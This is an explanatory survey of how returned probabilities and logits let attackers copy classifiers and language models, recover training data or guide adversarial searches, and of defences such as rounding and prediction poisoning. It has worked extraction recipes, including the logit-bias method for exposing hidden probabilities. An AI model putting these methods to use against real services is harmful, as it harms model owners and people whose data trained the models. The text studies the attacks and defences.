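# Output probabilities of machine learning models: how they are exploited and how they are protected

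## What output probabilities are and how they can be misused

An output probability is a machine learning model's numerical estimate of how likely one of its possible answers is. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, produces one for every class. At each step, a language model produces one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Many companies that rent out models over the internet return some of these probabilities along with the answer, and their customers use them to judge how far to trust it. The probabilities also reveal much more about the model than the answer alone, so they can help someone copy the model, recover private data from it or cause it to make mistakes.

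### From logits to probabilities

Most of a neural network's computation goes into turning the input into a list of internal numbers, the hidden state. A last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, and out comes one raw score for each possible output. These raw scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that the probability of output *i* with logit *z* is

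$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues describe language models in this form in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They put the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 100,000 tokens, so the model produces about 100,000 logits for each token it generates.

Three classes are enough to see how it works. Let A, B and C have the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, their sum is 11.107, and the probabilities come to about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Going backwards is nearly as easy. The natural logarithm of 0.665/0.245 is 1, give or take the rounding, which is the gap between the logits of A and B. The logarithm of 0.665/0.090 is 2, the gap between A and C. Only the common level has gone missing: logits of 7, 6 and 5 would have produced the same three probabilities. So the probabilities return the logits up to a constant that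 all of them share, and the constant has no bearing on which output wins or by how much. (This holds for ideal arithmetic. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, describe how rounding inside the computer can give away the constant too.)

Language-model services usually report the natural logarithm of each probability, called the log probability or logprob. In the example, the logprobs are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a longer answer is a product of many small numbers, which logarithms turn into a sum. If a model writes 23 as two tokens, the probability of 23 is the probability of "2" multiplied by the probability of "3" after "2". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reconstructs the probabilities of two-digit answers in this way.

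A service may also divide the logits by a setting called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities in the example to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, while a temperature close to zero gives A nearly all the probability. The service then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the few most likely tokens.

In work on classifiers, the full vector of probabilities is called a soft label, and the name of the most probable class alone, here A, is called a hard label. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, here 0.42.

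### Why users want the numbers

The most common use of output probabilities is to set a confidence threshold. The system accepts an answer if its probability is high enough and otherwise passes the case to a person. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions a commercial detector of phishing pages that works this way, with human security analysts reviewing the pages it marks as uncertain.

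A threshold's reliability depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match its rate of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with probability 0.8 are right. The softmax guarantees only that the probabilities sum to one, so a model can be wrong half the time on answers it gives with probability 0.95. Calibration therefore has to be checked by comparing the probabilities with the outcomes over many cases, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) does for factual claims. The usual measures of calibration cannot be calculated without the probabilities.

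Ranking also requires output probabilities. Suppose a user asks a language model whether each of fifty documents is relevant. The yes-or-no answers only sort the documents into two groups, but the logprob of "yes" minus the logprob of "no" gives a score that can rank all fifty. Researchers use the same kind of difference to detect preferences that don't appear in the model's text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a 2026 study of 41 open-weight models, gave the models stories in which an object is moved, and compared the logprobs of the words for the old and new locations. When a service doesn't provide logprobs, such studies can measure less. For this reason, *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) could score several commercial models only on accuracy.

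Outside auditors can also depend on output probabilities to check on the companies that serve models. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee asked whether an auditor could tell that a service was running a derivative of a known model. One logprob per token was the least disclosure they tested that made this screening possible, but it was not enough to identify which derivative was running.

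### What attackers want

Most of these attacks are black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no inside knowledge and sends queries through the same interface as any customer. The attacks have three aims.

One misuse of output probabilities is to copy the model. Model extraction covers both training a surrogate, a second model that imitates the original's answers, and recovering some of the original's actual parameters. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between a copy that matches the original's accuracy on some task and one that matches its outputs on every input, including its mistakes, which they call fidelity. Training one model on another's outputs is also an ordinary engineering technique called distillation, which companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. Soft labels help because they give the surrogate more information to imitate. Where a hard label only assigns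 a picture to class A, a soft label also shows that B was a plausible alternative and C much less so.

Attackers can also use output probabilities to recover data. Model inversion uses outputs to reconstruct training data or inputs, such as a hidden prompt (the instructions an operator places before the user's text). Membership inference tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set, which can be damaging if the training set consists of hospital patients. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) prove in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that a limit on membership inference puts no limit on how readily a language model will emit passages of its training text, so a service that has tested for one risk cannot assume it is safe from the other.

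The remaining aim is to steer the model's behaviour by finding an input that makes a classifier choose the wrong class or makes a language model produce what its developer meant to prevent. In a score-based attack, the attacker uses the returned probabilities to guide the search. Suppose a small change to an image lowers the probability of A from 0.665 to 0.655. The label is still A, but the attacker now knows that the change helped, so they keep it and try another. An attacker who sees only labels gets A for every attempt until one crosses the boundary into another class. Label-only attacks, which NIST calls "decision-based", are still possible. A well-known kind starts with an input that the model already puts in the wrong class and moves it along the boundary until it looks as much like the original image as possible.

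*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) points out that an attacker who has a good copy of a model, called a surrogate, can use it for the other two attacks, recovering training data or crafting deceptive inputs. Queries to the surrogate cost almost nothing and nobody monitors them. An attacker can therefore get round a defence that blocks score-based searches against the original model but leaves it easy to copy.

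### How much an interface gives away

Interfaces differ in how much of the output they show. For the three classes above, the main levels of access look like this:

| Access | What the service returns |
|---|---|
| All logits | A 2, B 1, C 0 |
| All probabilities | A 0.665, B 0.245, C 0.090 |
| Top-k probabilities, with k = 2 | A 0.665, B 0.245 |
| Top-k with a logit bias, with k = 2 and a bias of 3 on C | C 0.665, A 0.245 |
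| Label or text only | A |

Full logits disclose only the shared constant beyond what full probabilities disclose. Carlini and colleagues treat them as a teaching case and knew of no production service that returned them. For the early prediction services, the relevant level of output is full probabilities. With ten classes, each reply contains nine independent numbers, perhaps to many decimal places, whereas a hard label is just one of ten names. If the attacker knows the general form of the model, each of those numbers also gives an equation in the unknown parameters.

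Top-k probabilities are the probabilities of the *k* most likely outputs. For a classifier with few classes, leaving out the rest may hide nothing. In the example, C's probability must be one minus the sum of the others. For a language model, the remaining probability is spread across some 100,000 tokens, and the top-k values don't show how. This obstructs attackers and researchers who need the full distribution, though it should make little difference to an attacker who needs only the highest probability. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* worked with the top five tokens and excluded cases from any analysis that needed the full distribution when the valid answers among those five had a total probability below 0.90.

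A user can reveal tokens hidden by a top-k limit with a logit bias, a setting that adds a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. The setting has ordinary uses, such as keeping a model to a fixed set of answers or discouraging a word, and in 2023 OpenAI's interface accepted biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens at once. In the example, adding 3 to the logit of C makes the logits of A, B and C 2, 1 and 3. C now appears in the output with probability 0.665, against 0.245 for A, and the logarithm of 0.665/0.245 shows that C's logit is 1 above A's. Subtracting the added 3 puts C's original logit 2 below A's, which is correct. Repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary recovers all the gaps between logits, so when users can set the bias freely, a top-k limit mainly raises the number of queries they need.

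An interface that returns only text can still leak probabilities if it lets users set a logit bias, a number added to a token's logit. If token A's logit is 1 higher than token B's and the temperature is zero, the answer switches from A to B when the user raises the bias on B past 1. Binary search finds this switching point quickly, which reveals the gap between the two logits. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes this procedure for every word in a vocabulary. Users can also estimate probabilities less precisely by sampling repeatedly at a temperature of 1. A token with a probability of 0.665 should appear in about 665 of 1,000 draws, but a token with a probability of one in a million would take millions of draws to measure. Without logit bias or random sampling, each query reveals only the top-ranked output.

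Commercial services vary widely in how many log probabilities they return. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists some closed models that return up to 20 per token and others that return none.

### Withholding the numbers or altering them

A company that wants to protect its model can withhold numbers, which means moving down the table: fewer probabilities, no logit bias, or the label alone. Or it can go on returning probabilities and alter them, by rounding, by adding random noise, or by a calculated distortion designed to mislead whoever trains on them. The general name for deliberate changes of this sort is output perturbation. (Limits on the number of queries and monitoring for suspicious patterns are common too, but they leave the numbers as they are.)

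Both approaches make the output less useful to legitimate users. Suppose the service reports 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The answer is still A, so the service's accuracy has not changed. An attacker who takes logarithms now gets gaps of about 0.51 and 0.92 instead of the true gaps of 1 and 2. But a customer who accepts only answers above 0.6 will now send this case to a human, and anyone checking the model's calibration will also be measuring the distortion. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists usefulness to legitimate customers among the defender's goals.

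All of these defences face the same difficulty, which is that users and attackers receive the same numbers. The service sees the query and the account but can seldom tell reliably what the reply is for. Sometimes even the technique is the same. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) presents one method both for exposing details that a company keeps secret and for checking whether the company has quietly updated its model. *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias* (Plaud and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit bias to check calibration where a service hides its probabilities, with a query that an attacker could also run. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" has a probability above 0.9 exactly when it remains the more likely answer after "no" has received a bias of 2.2, the logarithm of 0.9/0.1.

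An attacker can also design an attack with knowledge of the defence in place, which is called an adaptive attack. Such an attack may succeed where one that takes the returned probabilities at face value fails. For example, if the service adds fresh random noise to every reply, the attacker can repeat the query and average the replies. If the service distorts the probabilities but preserves the winning label, the attacker can ignore the probabilities and use the labels.

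Defences are possible only to the extent that people need different things from the probabilities. A customer with a threshold of 0.6 needs one number, correct to a digit or so, while someone copying the model benefits from the third and fourth decimals of unlikely classes, so rounding hurts the copier far more than the customer. But a researcher comparing two improbable words needs those decimals as much as the copier does, and no rounding rule can give them to the researcher while withholding them from the copier.

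## Copying classifiers at BigML and Amazon from their confidence scores

By 2016 several companies offered machine learning as an online service. A customer uploaded a table of data, and the service trained a classifier on it and returned predictions for any new cases the customer sent. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) looked at five platforms (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, BigML and PredictionIO) and worked out how many predictions someone would need to copy a model. All except PredictionIO returned a confidence score with each label, typically the probability of the class. BigML gave the score to five decimal places and Amazon to sixteen significant digits.

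Google and BigML let a model's owner charge other customers for predictions, so those customers could save money by copying the model. Amazon didn't offer this, but it charged $0.0001 per prediction and didn't let customers download the models they had trained there. Tramèr and colleagues attacked only models they had trained on public data in their own accounts, and they reported the attacks to the affected companies in February 2016.

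"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" (2016) reports attacks that copied models hosted on Amazon and BigML. On Amazon, copying a model that recognises handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying one that sorts adults into two income groups took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. On BigML, copying a credit-risk model took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for replies. Each copy gave the same label as the original on every input tested.

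### Solving for the weights of a logistic regression

Amazon's classifiers were logistic regressions. With two classes, such a model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and puts the total through the logistic function, which is the two-class form of the softmax:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

An attacker who sees *p* can undo the last step, because

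$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

The attacker chose *x* and can calculate the left-hand side, so each reply gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to find them, as long as no query is a combination of the others.

Take a model with two features, weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three queries:

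| Query | Returned probability | ln(p/(1−p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The first query gives the bias, and subtracting it from the other two results gives the weights, 2 and −1. These values are exact if the service returns unrounded probabilities. With probabilities rounded to three decimal places, as in the table, the attacker would get weights of 2.000 and −0.996 and a bias of 0.498, which are close enough for most purposes.

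Across their two-class data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to copy a model. The copies always gave the same labels as the originals, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data. The queries can be random and don't depend on earlier replies, so the attacker can send them all in one batch.

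With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and the equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically, adjusting a guess until its probabilities matched the returned ones. For a five-class model with 530 unknowns, 530 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on all test inputs, and 265 queries produced one that agreed on 99.96 per cent. The method worked less well on a small neural network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknowns, because the numerical search can stop at a good but incorrect solution. With 2,225 queries, the copy agreed with the network on 98.68 per cent of test inputs, and with 11,125 it agreed on 99.96 per cent.

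Amazon transformed the data before the model received it, which complicated the attack. By default it divided each numeric feature into bins and gave every bin its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bins by varying one feature at a time and noting where the score jumped. Amazon also accepted queries with missing features and treated those features as zeros, so the attackers could isolate one unknown at a time.

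### Finding the paths of a decision tree

BigML's customers could charge for the use of their models, which were decision trees. A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as whether its size is above 40, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. A tree has no weights for an attacker to solve for. But every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score, and a score with five decimal places seldom appears at another leaf, so an attacker can use it to identify the leaf.

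Suppose an input with size 50 and colour red returns a certain score. The attacker changes the size to 0 and then to 100, and the score changes both times, so the tree must test size somewhere along the path. Using binary search, the attacker finds that the score changes at 40 and at 60. The attacker then tries the other colours, and each gives a different score from red. The attacker now knows that this leaf holds red inputs with sizes between 40 and 60, and has several new leaves to explore in the same way. The search ends when there are no new leaves to explore.

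The attack can miss a split in a decision tree if the leaves on both sides have the same label and score. A tree that predicts how people like their steak cooked had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct label and score combinations, and the copy matched it on 92.45 per cent of test inputs. If a query left out a feature that the tree needed, BigML returned the prediction for the point where the input stopped, along with a list of the features involved. To avoid the problem of missed splits, the attackers could therefore start with an empty query and rebuild the tree from the top. This took 4,013 queries for the steak tree and gave a perfect match. For a tree of 318 leaves built from tax records, it cut the queries needed from 101,057 to 29,609.

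### Rounding the scores or leaving them out

An obvious defence is to return fewer digits. If the service in the worked example rounds to one decimal, the three replies become 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the attacker calculates weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of about 0.41. These are 10 to 19 per cent too small in magnitude, but the labels hardly change. The original model's decision boundary is the line *x*₂ = 2*x*₁ + 0.5, and the copy's is *x*₂ = 2.21*x*₁ + 0.5. If both features range from −1 to 1, the two models give the same label on about 98.5 per cent of inputs.

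Tramèr and colleagues found much the same in their experiments on multiclass regressions. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than their best attack using labels alone. On two of the classification trees, the attack worked as well as before until scores were rounded to two decimals. On the other classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely damaged it, because more leaves then shared a score. Rounding did not protect trees that predict a quantity, such as a price, because the predicted value itself identifies the leaf.

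These tests treated the rounded numbers as exact, but an attacker who knows the rounding rule can recover the weights more accurately. In the example, the attacker keeps the second feature at 0 and slowly raises the first. The reply changes from 0.6 to 0.7 when the first feature is 0.0595, where the unrounded probability must be 0.65, and from 0.7 to 0.8 at 0.2993, where it must be 0.75. At these points ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) is 0.619 and 1.099, and dividing the difference by the distance between the points again gives the weight of 2. A binary search locates each point to within a millionth in about 20 queries, so rounding increases the number of queries needed to copy this model but does not hide its weights.

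A label on its own is the extreme case of rounding, since in a two-class model it amounts to the probability rounded to 0 or 1. The attacker can still find the points where the probability is 0.5, and these give the boundary between the classes. They don't give the scale: weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 1 produce exactly the same labels as the original model. Tramèr and colleagues tested an older attack of this kind, by Lowd and Meek, which needed about 2,050 queries on average for two-class regressions. They also tried adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a copy, finds inputs about which the copy is least certain, asks the service to label them and trains again. The average numbers of queries compare as follows:

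| Model | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41, perfect match | 827, over 99% agreement |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 260, perfect match | 26,000, over 99.9% agreement |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410, over 99.9% agreement | 108,200, 99.16% agreement |

Removing the confidence scores made copying roughly 20 to 100 times as expensive. At Google's minimum price, 26,000 queries would still have cost only $13. For the neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying would save an attacker any money over paying for predictions as an ordinary customer. They didn't try to copy decision trees from labels alone, so the case for withholding scores is least settled for decision trees, the models that BigML's customers were selling.

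### Accuracy and fidelity

All the percentages above measure fidelity, which is how often the copy agrees with the original, even where the original is wrong. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) separately measure accuracy, which is how often the copy is right, because a copy can do better on one measure than the other. If two classifiers are each right on 90 inputs out of 100 but make entirely different mistakes, they agree on only 80. Someone who wants to avoid paying for a service needs an accurate copy, while someone who wants to use the copy to find inputs that fool the original needs fidelity.

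A copier with plenty of unlabelled data can get good accuracy cheaply. On a standard collection of pictures of house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy with the original's answers to just 250 images, plus many images for which they had requested no answer. It was right 95.82 per cent of the time, against 97.36 per cent for the original. They also copied an image classifier that its makers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. It had 1,000 classes, and showing the copier only the top five probabilities made no real difference: in one comparison, the agreement was 86.67 per cent with the top five and 86.36 per cent with all 1,000. (Agreement here means that the original's first choice was among the copy's five best guesses.)

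Perfect fidelity is much harder to reach by training. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same answers about pictures of clothing. Even when they fixed the random starting weights and the order of the data, small variations in the hardware's arithmetic limited agreement to 93.7 per cent on ordinary test images. Without fixing them, agreement was 93.4 per cent on those images and 60.2 per cent on random noise. The limit depends on the task, and agreement on the house numbers was above 97 per cent, but more queries can't remove the randomness in training.

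### Calculating a network's weights exactly

Jagielski and colleagues got past this limit by calculating the weights directly, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for logistic regression. Their method works on networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The logits of such a network change in straight lines with the input, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off.

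An attacker can find the ratio of a neuron's weights from the bend it creates in a logit. Suppose a neuron computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5, applies the ReLU and contributes three times the result to the logit. When the neuron switches on, the logit's slope changes by 6 in the direction of *x*₁ and by −3 in the direction of *x*₂. The attacker can measure both changes by taking tiny steps on each side of the bend, and their ratio gives the ratio of the weights, 2 to −1. The scale doesn't matter, because larger weights going into the neuron can be balanced by a smaller one coming out. The attacker still doesn't know the sign, meaning the side of the bend on which the neuron is active. The functions max(0, *z*) and max(0, −*z*) have the same bend and differ only by a linear term, so the attacker needs further queries to tell them apart.

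For a network with one hidden layer and 12,500 parameters, about 150,000 queries produced a copy that gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. For one with 100,000 parameters, about 1.2 million queries produced a copy that differed on two images. But the attack needed logits in 64-bit precision, because rounding is enough to hide the small differences from which it calculates slopes. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that perturbing the scores, leaving some out or returning only labels would each break the attack.

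Later researchers used ideas from code-breaking to extend the method to deeper networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the weights like the secret key of a cipher. According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), the first method with a running time that grew at a manageable rate with the size of a deep network appeared in 2024, and the first complete attack on trained deep networks followed in 2026. Both results relied on logits.

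Attackers can also recover a network's weights from labels alone. In a ReLU network, the boundary between two classes is made up of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds the boundary by binary search, looks for its bends and measures the direction of the flat pieces on each side. Several bends caused by the same neuron reveal its weights, apart from the sign. The sign has been harder to find. A method from 2024 took exponential time, and a faster one from 2025 was tested on trained networks only with access to their internal states, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

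Ito and colleagues find the sign by statistically comparing bends the attacker has already collected, usually without further queries. About 50 bends per neuron were enough to get 506 of 510 signs right in a network with layers of 128 neurons. They then ran the whole attack using only labels on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 random noise inputs. This figure doesn't show how well the copies would do on real images.

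Progress on the remaining steps has been quick. *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives another way to recover signs from labels, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) sorts bends by neuron several orders of magnitude faster, including on LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites the label-only results as evidence that reducing the precision of outputs does not generally prevent extraction. But *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that some neurons almost never switch, which makes their bends very hard to find, and that the effort of finding them can grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

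None of these attacks comes close to copying a large language model, for reasons that can be inferred from the conditions they require. Ito and colleagues assume a fully connected ReLU network of known size, high-precision arithmetic and an attacker who can submit any list of real numbers. Users of a language model submit tokens, which have no values in between, so they can't close in on a bend in tiny steps. Most language models also contain attention layers and use smooth functions in place of ReLUs, so their outputs aren't made of flat pieces. Jagielski and colleagues used about 12 queries per parameter on their one-layer networks. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 84 billion queries, and errors in the early layers would still spoil the calculation of the later ones. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer from OpenAI's language models.

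### Approximate copies from a hundred labels

An attacker who doesn't need the exact weights can copy a model with far fewer labels. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) copied graph neural networks, which classify items by their features and their links to other items. Their attacker gets 100 labels and no confidence scores, but has a lot of unlabelled data of the same kind as the original model's training data.

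Most of the attack takes place before the first query. A graph neural network has an encoder, which turns an item and its neighbours into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a label. Earlier research had found that an encoder with random weights is often nearly as useful as a trained one, so the attacker uses random weights. They run all their data through this encoder, divide the results into 100 clusters and ask the service to label the item nearest the centre of each. Then they train a small head on the 100 answers. Across five data sets, the copies agreed with the originals on 73.6 to 92.7 per cent of items. On data from Reddit, agreement was 82.7 per cent when the queries were chosen by cluster, against 77.0 per cent with 100 random queries. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), a comparison of attacks on such networks, likewise finds that using queries efficiently matters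 more than being able to make many of them.

Richer output still helped the attacker. On the data set with the worst result, an older method that also received the original's internal representations reached 81.0 per cent, against 73.6 per cent from labels alone. These copies match the original much less closely than the ones Tramèr and colleagues made, so they would suit someone who wants a cheap substitute better than someone who needs the original's exact mistakes.

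A service that returns only labels has no scores to distort, but it can deliberately return some wrong labels. Podhajski and colleagues tested a version of this defence that changes 10 per cent of the answers at random. Their attack remained the most effective of those they compared, and the defence would also have given wrong answers to the service's honest customers.

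## Altering returned probabilities to spoil a copy

Rounding removes digits regardless of how an attacker would use them. Since about 2018, researchers have tried choosing the returned probabilities specifically to make a surrogate trained on them perform badly. These defences are aimed at attackers who train a neural network on thousands of answers, rather than those who solve equations for the exact weights. How well they work depends partly on how much unaltered probabilities would help such an attacker.

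### What soft labels add to training

The usual way to train a surrogate is distillation, in the form that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015. For an attacker who sends *N* inputs, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, give the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_i}{T}\right) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\hat z_i}{T}\right)\right)$$

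*z*ᵢ is the original model's logits on input *i*, *ẑ*ᵢ is the surrogate's, and *T* is a temperature. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the classes, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. An attacker who receives probabilities instead of logits can take their logarithms and use the same loss.

Suppose the original returns 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for classes A, B and C, and an untrained surrogate gives each class a probability of one third. At a temperature of 1, the loss pushes each of the surrogate's logits in proportion to the difference between the two models' probabilities for that class. This pushes A up by 0.332, B down by 0.088 and C down by 0.243. A hard label of A is equivalent to probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, so it pushes A up by 0.667 and B and C down by 0.333 each. It keeps pushing until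 the surrogate gives A a probability of 1, instead of the original's 0.665.

*Black-Box Dissector* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a bird species classifier that gave one picture a probability of 0.1364 of being an Anna's hummingbird and 0.1165 of being a common yellowthroat. A hard label, which names only the most likely class, would hide how close the two were. When the service returned only hard labels, the accuracy of copies made by existing attacks fell by as much as 30.5 per cent.

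The probabilities from some other originals help a surrogate much less. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate was right 47.3 per cent of the time when trained with soft labels and 47.0 per cent with hard ones. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 81.4 and 81.6 per cent. The CIFAR-10 original gave its first choice a probability above 0.99999 on at least half the test pictures, which left almost nothing for the other classes.

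The two results are compatible. The attackers in *Black-Box Dissector* sent pictures unlike those the original model had been trained on, and classifiers' predictions tend to be less confident on such pictures. Ullah and Khojasteh's attacker sent the original model's own training pictures. Soft labels seem to help an attacker most when the original model's predictions are less confident, so this attacker probably gained little from them and lost little when they were distorted.

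### Turning the surrogate's training off course

An early design by Lee, Edwards and colleagues passed the probabilities through a function that gives the same output for several inputs, so an attacker could not simply reverse it to recover the original values. The design did not change which label had the highest probability. In 2019, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed prediction poisoning, which interferes with a surrogate model's training steps.

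A surrogate learns by repeatedly changing its weights *w* in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For an input *x* with returned probabilities *y*, that direction is

$$G^{\mathsf T} y, \qquad G = \nabla_w \log F(x; w)$$

where *F* is the surrogate. The matrix *G* has one row for each class, and each row is the change in weights that would raise the log probability of that class fastest. The training step is the sum of these rows, weighted by the returned probabilities. By choosing the probabilities, the service therefore partly chooses the step.

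Prediction poisoning looks for altered probabilities *ỹ* that turn the step as far as possible from its true direction:

$$\max_{\tilde y} \left\| \frac{G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y}{\|G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y\|_2} - \frac{G^{\mathsf T}y}{\|G^{\mathsf T}y\|_2} \right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde y - y\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

Both fractions are vectors of length one, so the expression equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. ε limits the total change to the probabilities, and the altered values must be non-negative and add up to one.

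In an example with a two-weight surrogate, the rows of *G* are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, −1) for C. The true probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give a step of (0.575, 0.155). With ε = 0.4, the service can move 0.2 of probability from some classes to others. The best choice is to move it from B to C, which gives 0.665, 0.045 and 0.290. This turns the step by about 48 degrees, to (0.375, −0.245). A customer who looks only at the leading class still sees A with probability 0.665.

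In practice, the service cannot calculate *G* for the attacker's network because it doesn't have that network. Orekondy and colleagues used a stand-in network with random weights, assuming that what misleads one network will mislead another. Their method is also slow because computing all of *G* takes a separate backward pass through the stand-in for every class.

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, made the problem easier by replacing the angle with a fixed target direction *z*. Their method, gradient redirection, maximises how far the step goes in that direction:

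$$\max_{\tilde y}\; \tilde y^{\mathsf T} G z$$

under the same limits. Each class now has a single value, its entry in *Gz*, and the best solution is to take probability from the classes with the lowest values and give it to the class with the highest, until the total change reaches ε. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this is optimal. They also calculate *Gz* without calculating *G*, at a cost of about three extra forward passes through the stand-in, however many classes there are.

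If *z* points directly opposite to the true step in the example, the values are −0.575 for A, −0.155 for B and 0.730 for C. The service moves 0.2 from A to C and returns 0.465, 0.245 and 0.290. The step turns by only 29 degrees, but its progress in the true direction falls by about 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under prediction poisoning. The drawback is that A's returned probability is lower, although it is still the highest of the three.

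Pointing against the true step can let distortions on different inputs cancel out during training. In their full defence, Mazeika and colleagues therefore use the same target for every input, with all entries equal to one, so that the errors build up. They also train the stand-in on the attacker's own queries, which makes it more like the surrogate. To do this, they assume that the service sees all the queries before the attacker starts training, but a real service would have to answer the first query before seeing the rest.

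Defences can be compared by how much they damage the copy for a given loss of accuracy to customers. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, an attacker with suitable pictures could make a copy that was wrong 9 per cent of the time without a defence. When the defender accepted one extra percentage point of error in its own answers, prediction poisoning raised the copy's error to 12.6 per cent and gradient redirection to 16.4 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the two defences were almost level, raising the copy's error from 35.5 per cent to 43.0 and 43.4 per cent respectively.

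These are real losses, but a copy that is right 83.6 per cent of the time may still be worth having. The effect also shrinks when the altered probabilities must stay close to the originals. With a cap of 0.2 on the average total change, gradient redirection raised the copy's error on CIFAR-10 only to 10.1 per cent. With a cap of 0.5, which lets the service move a quarter of the probability in an average answer, the error reached 15.5 per cent.

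A model's owner can also train the distortion into the model itself. In *Isolation and Induction*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) train the model alongside a simulated surrogate and penalise the model whenever its answers would give the surrogate a useful training step. The owner has to retrain the model, but the finished version doesn't need the surrogate while serving customers, and Guo and colleagues report that it runs up to 25.4 times as fast as earlier defences.

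### Misleading only on unfamiliar inputs

All these distortions affect honest customers too. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, try to spare them by using a difference between the inputs that customers and copiers send. Customers of a dog-breed classifier send pictures of dogs, while someone copying it may not have many and may send pictures of cats instead.

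Adaptive Misinformation uses the original's highest probability, *y*max, to judge whether an input is familiar. It blends the honest answer *f*(*x*) with the answer of a second model, *f̂*(*x*), which its makers have trained to give the correct class a low probability:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

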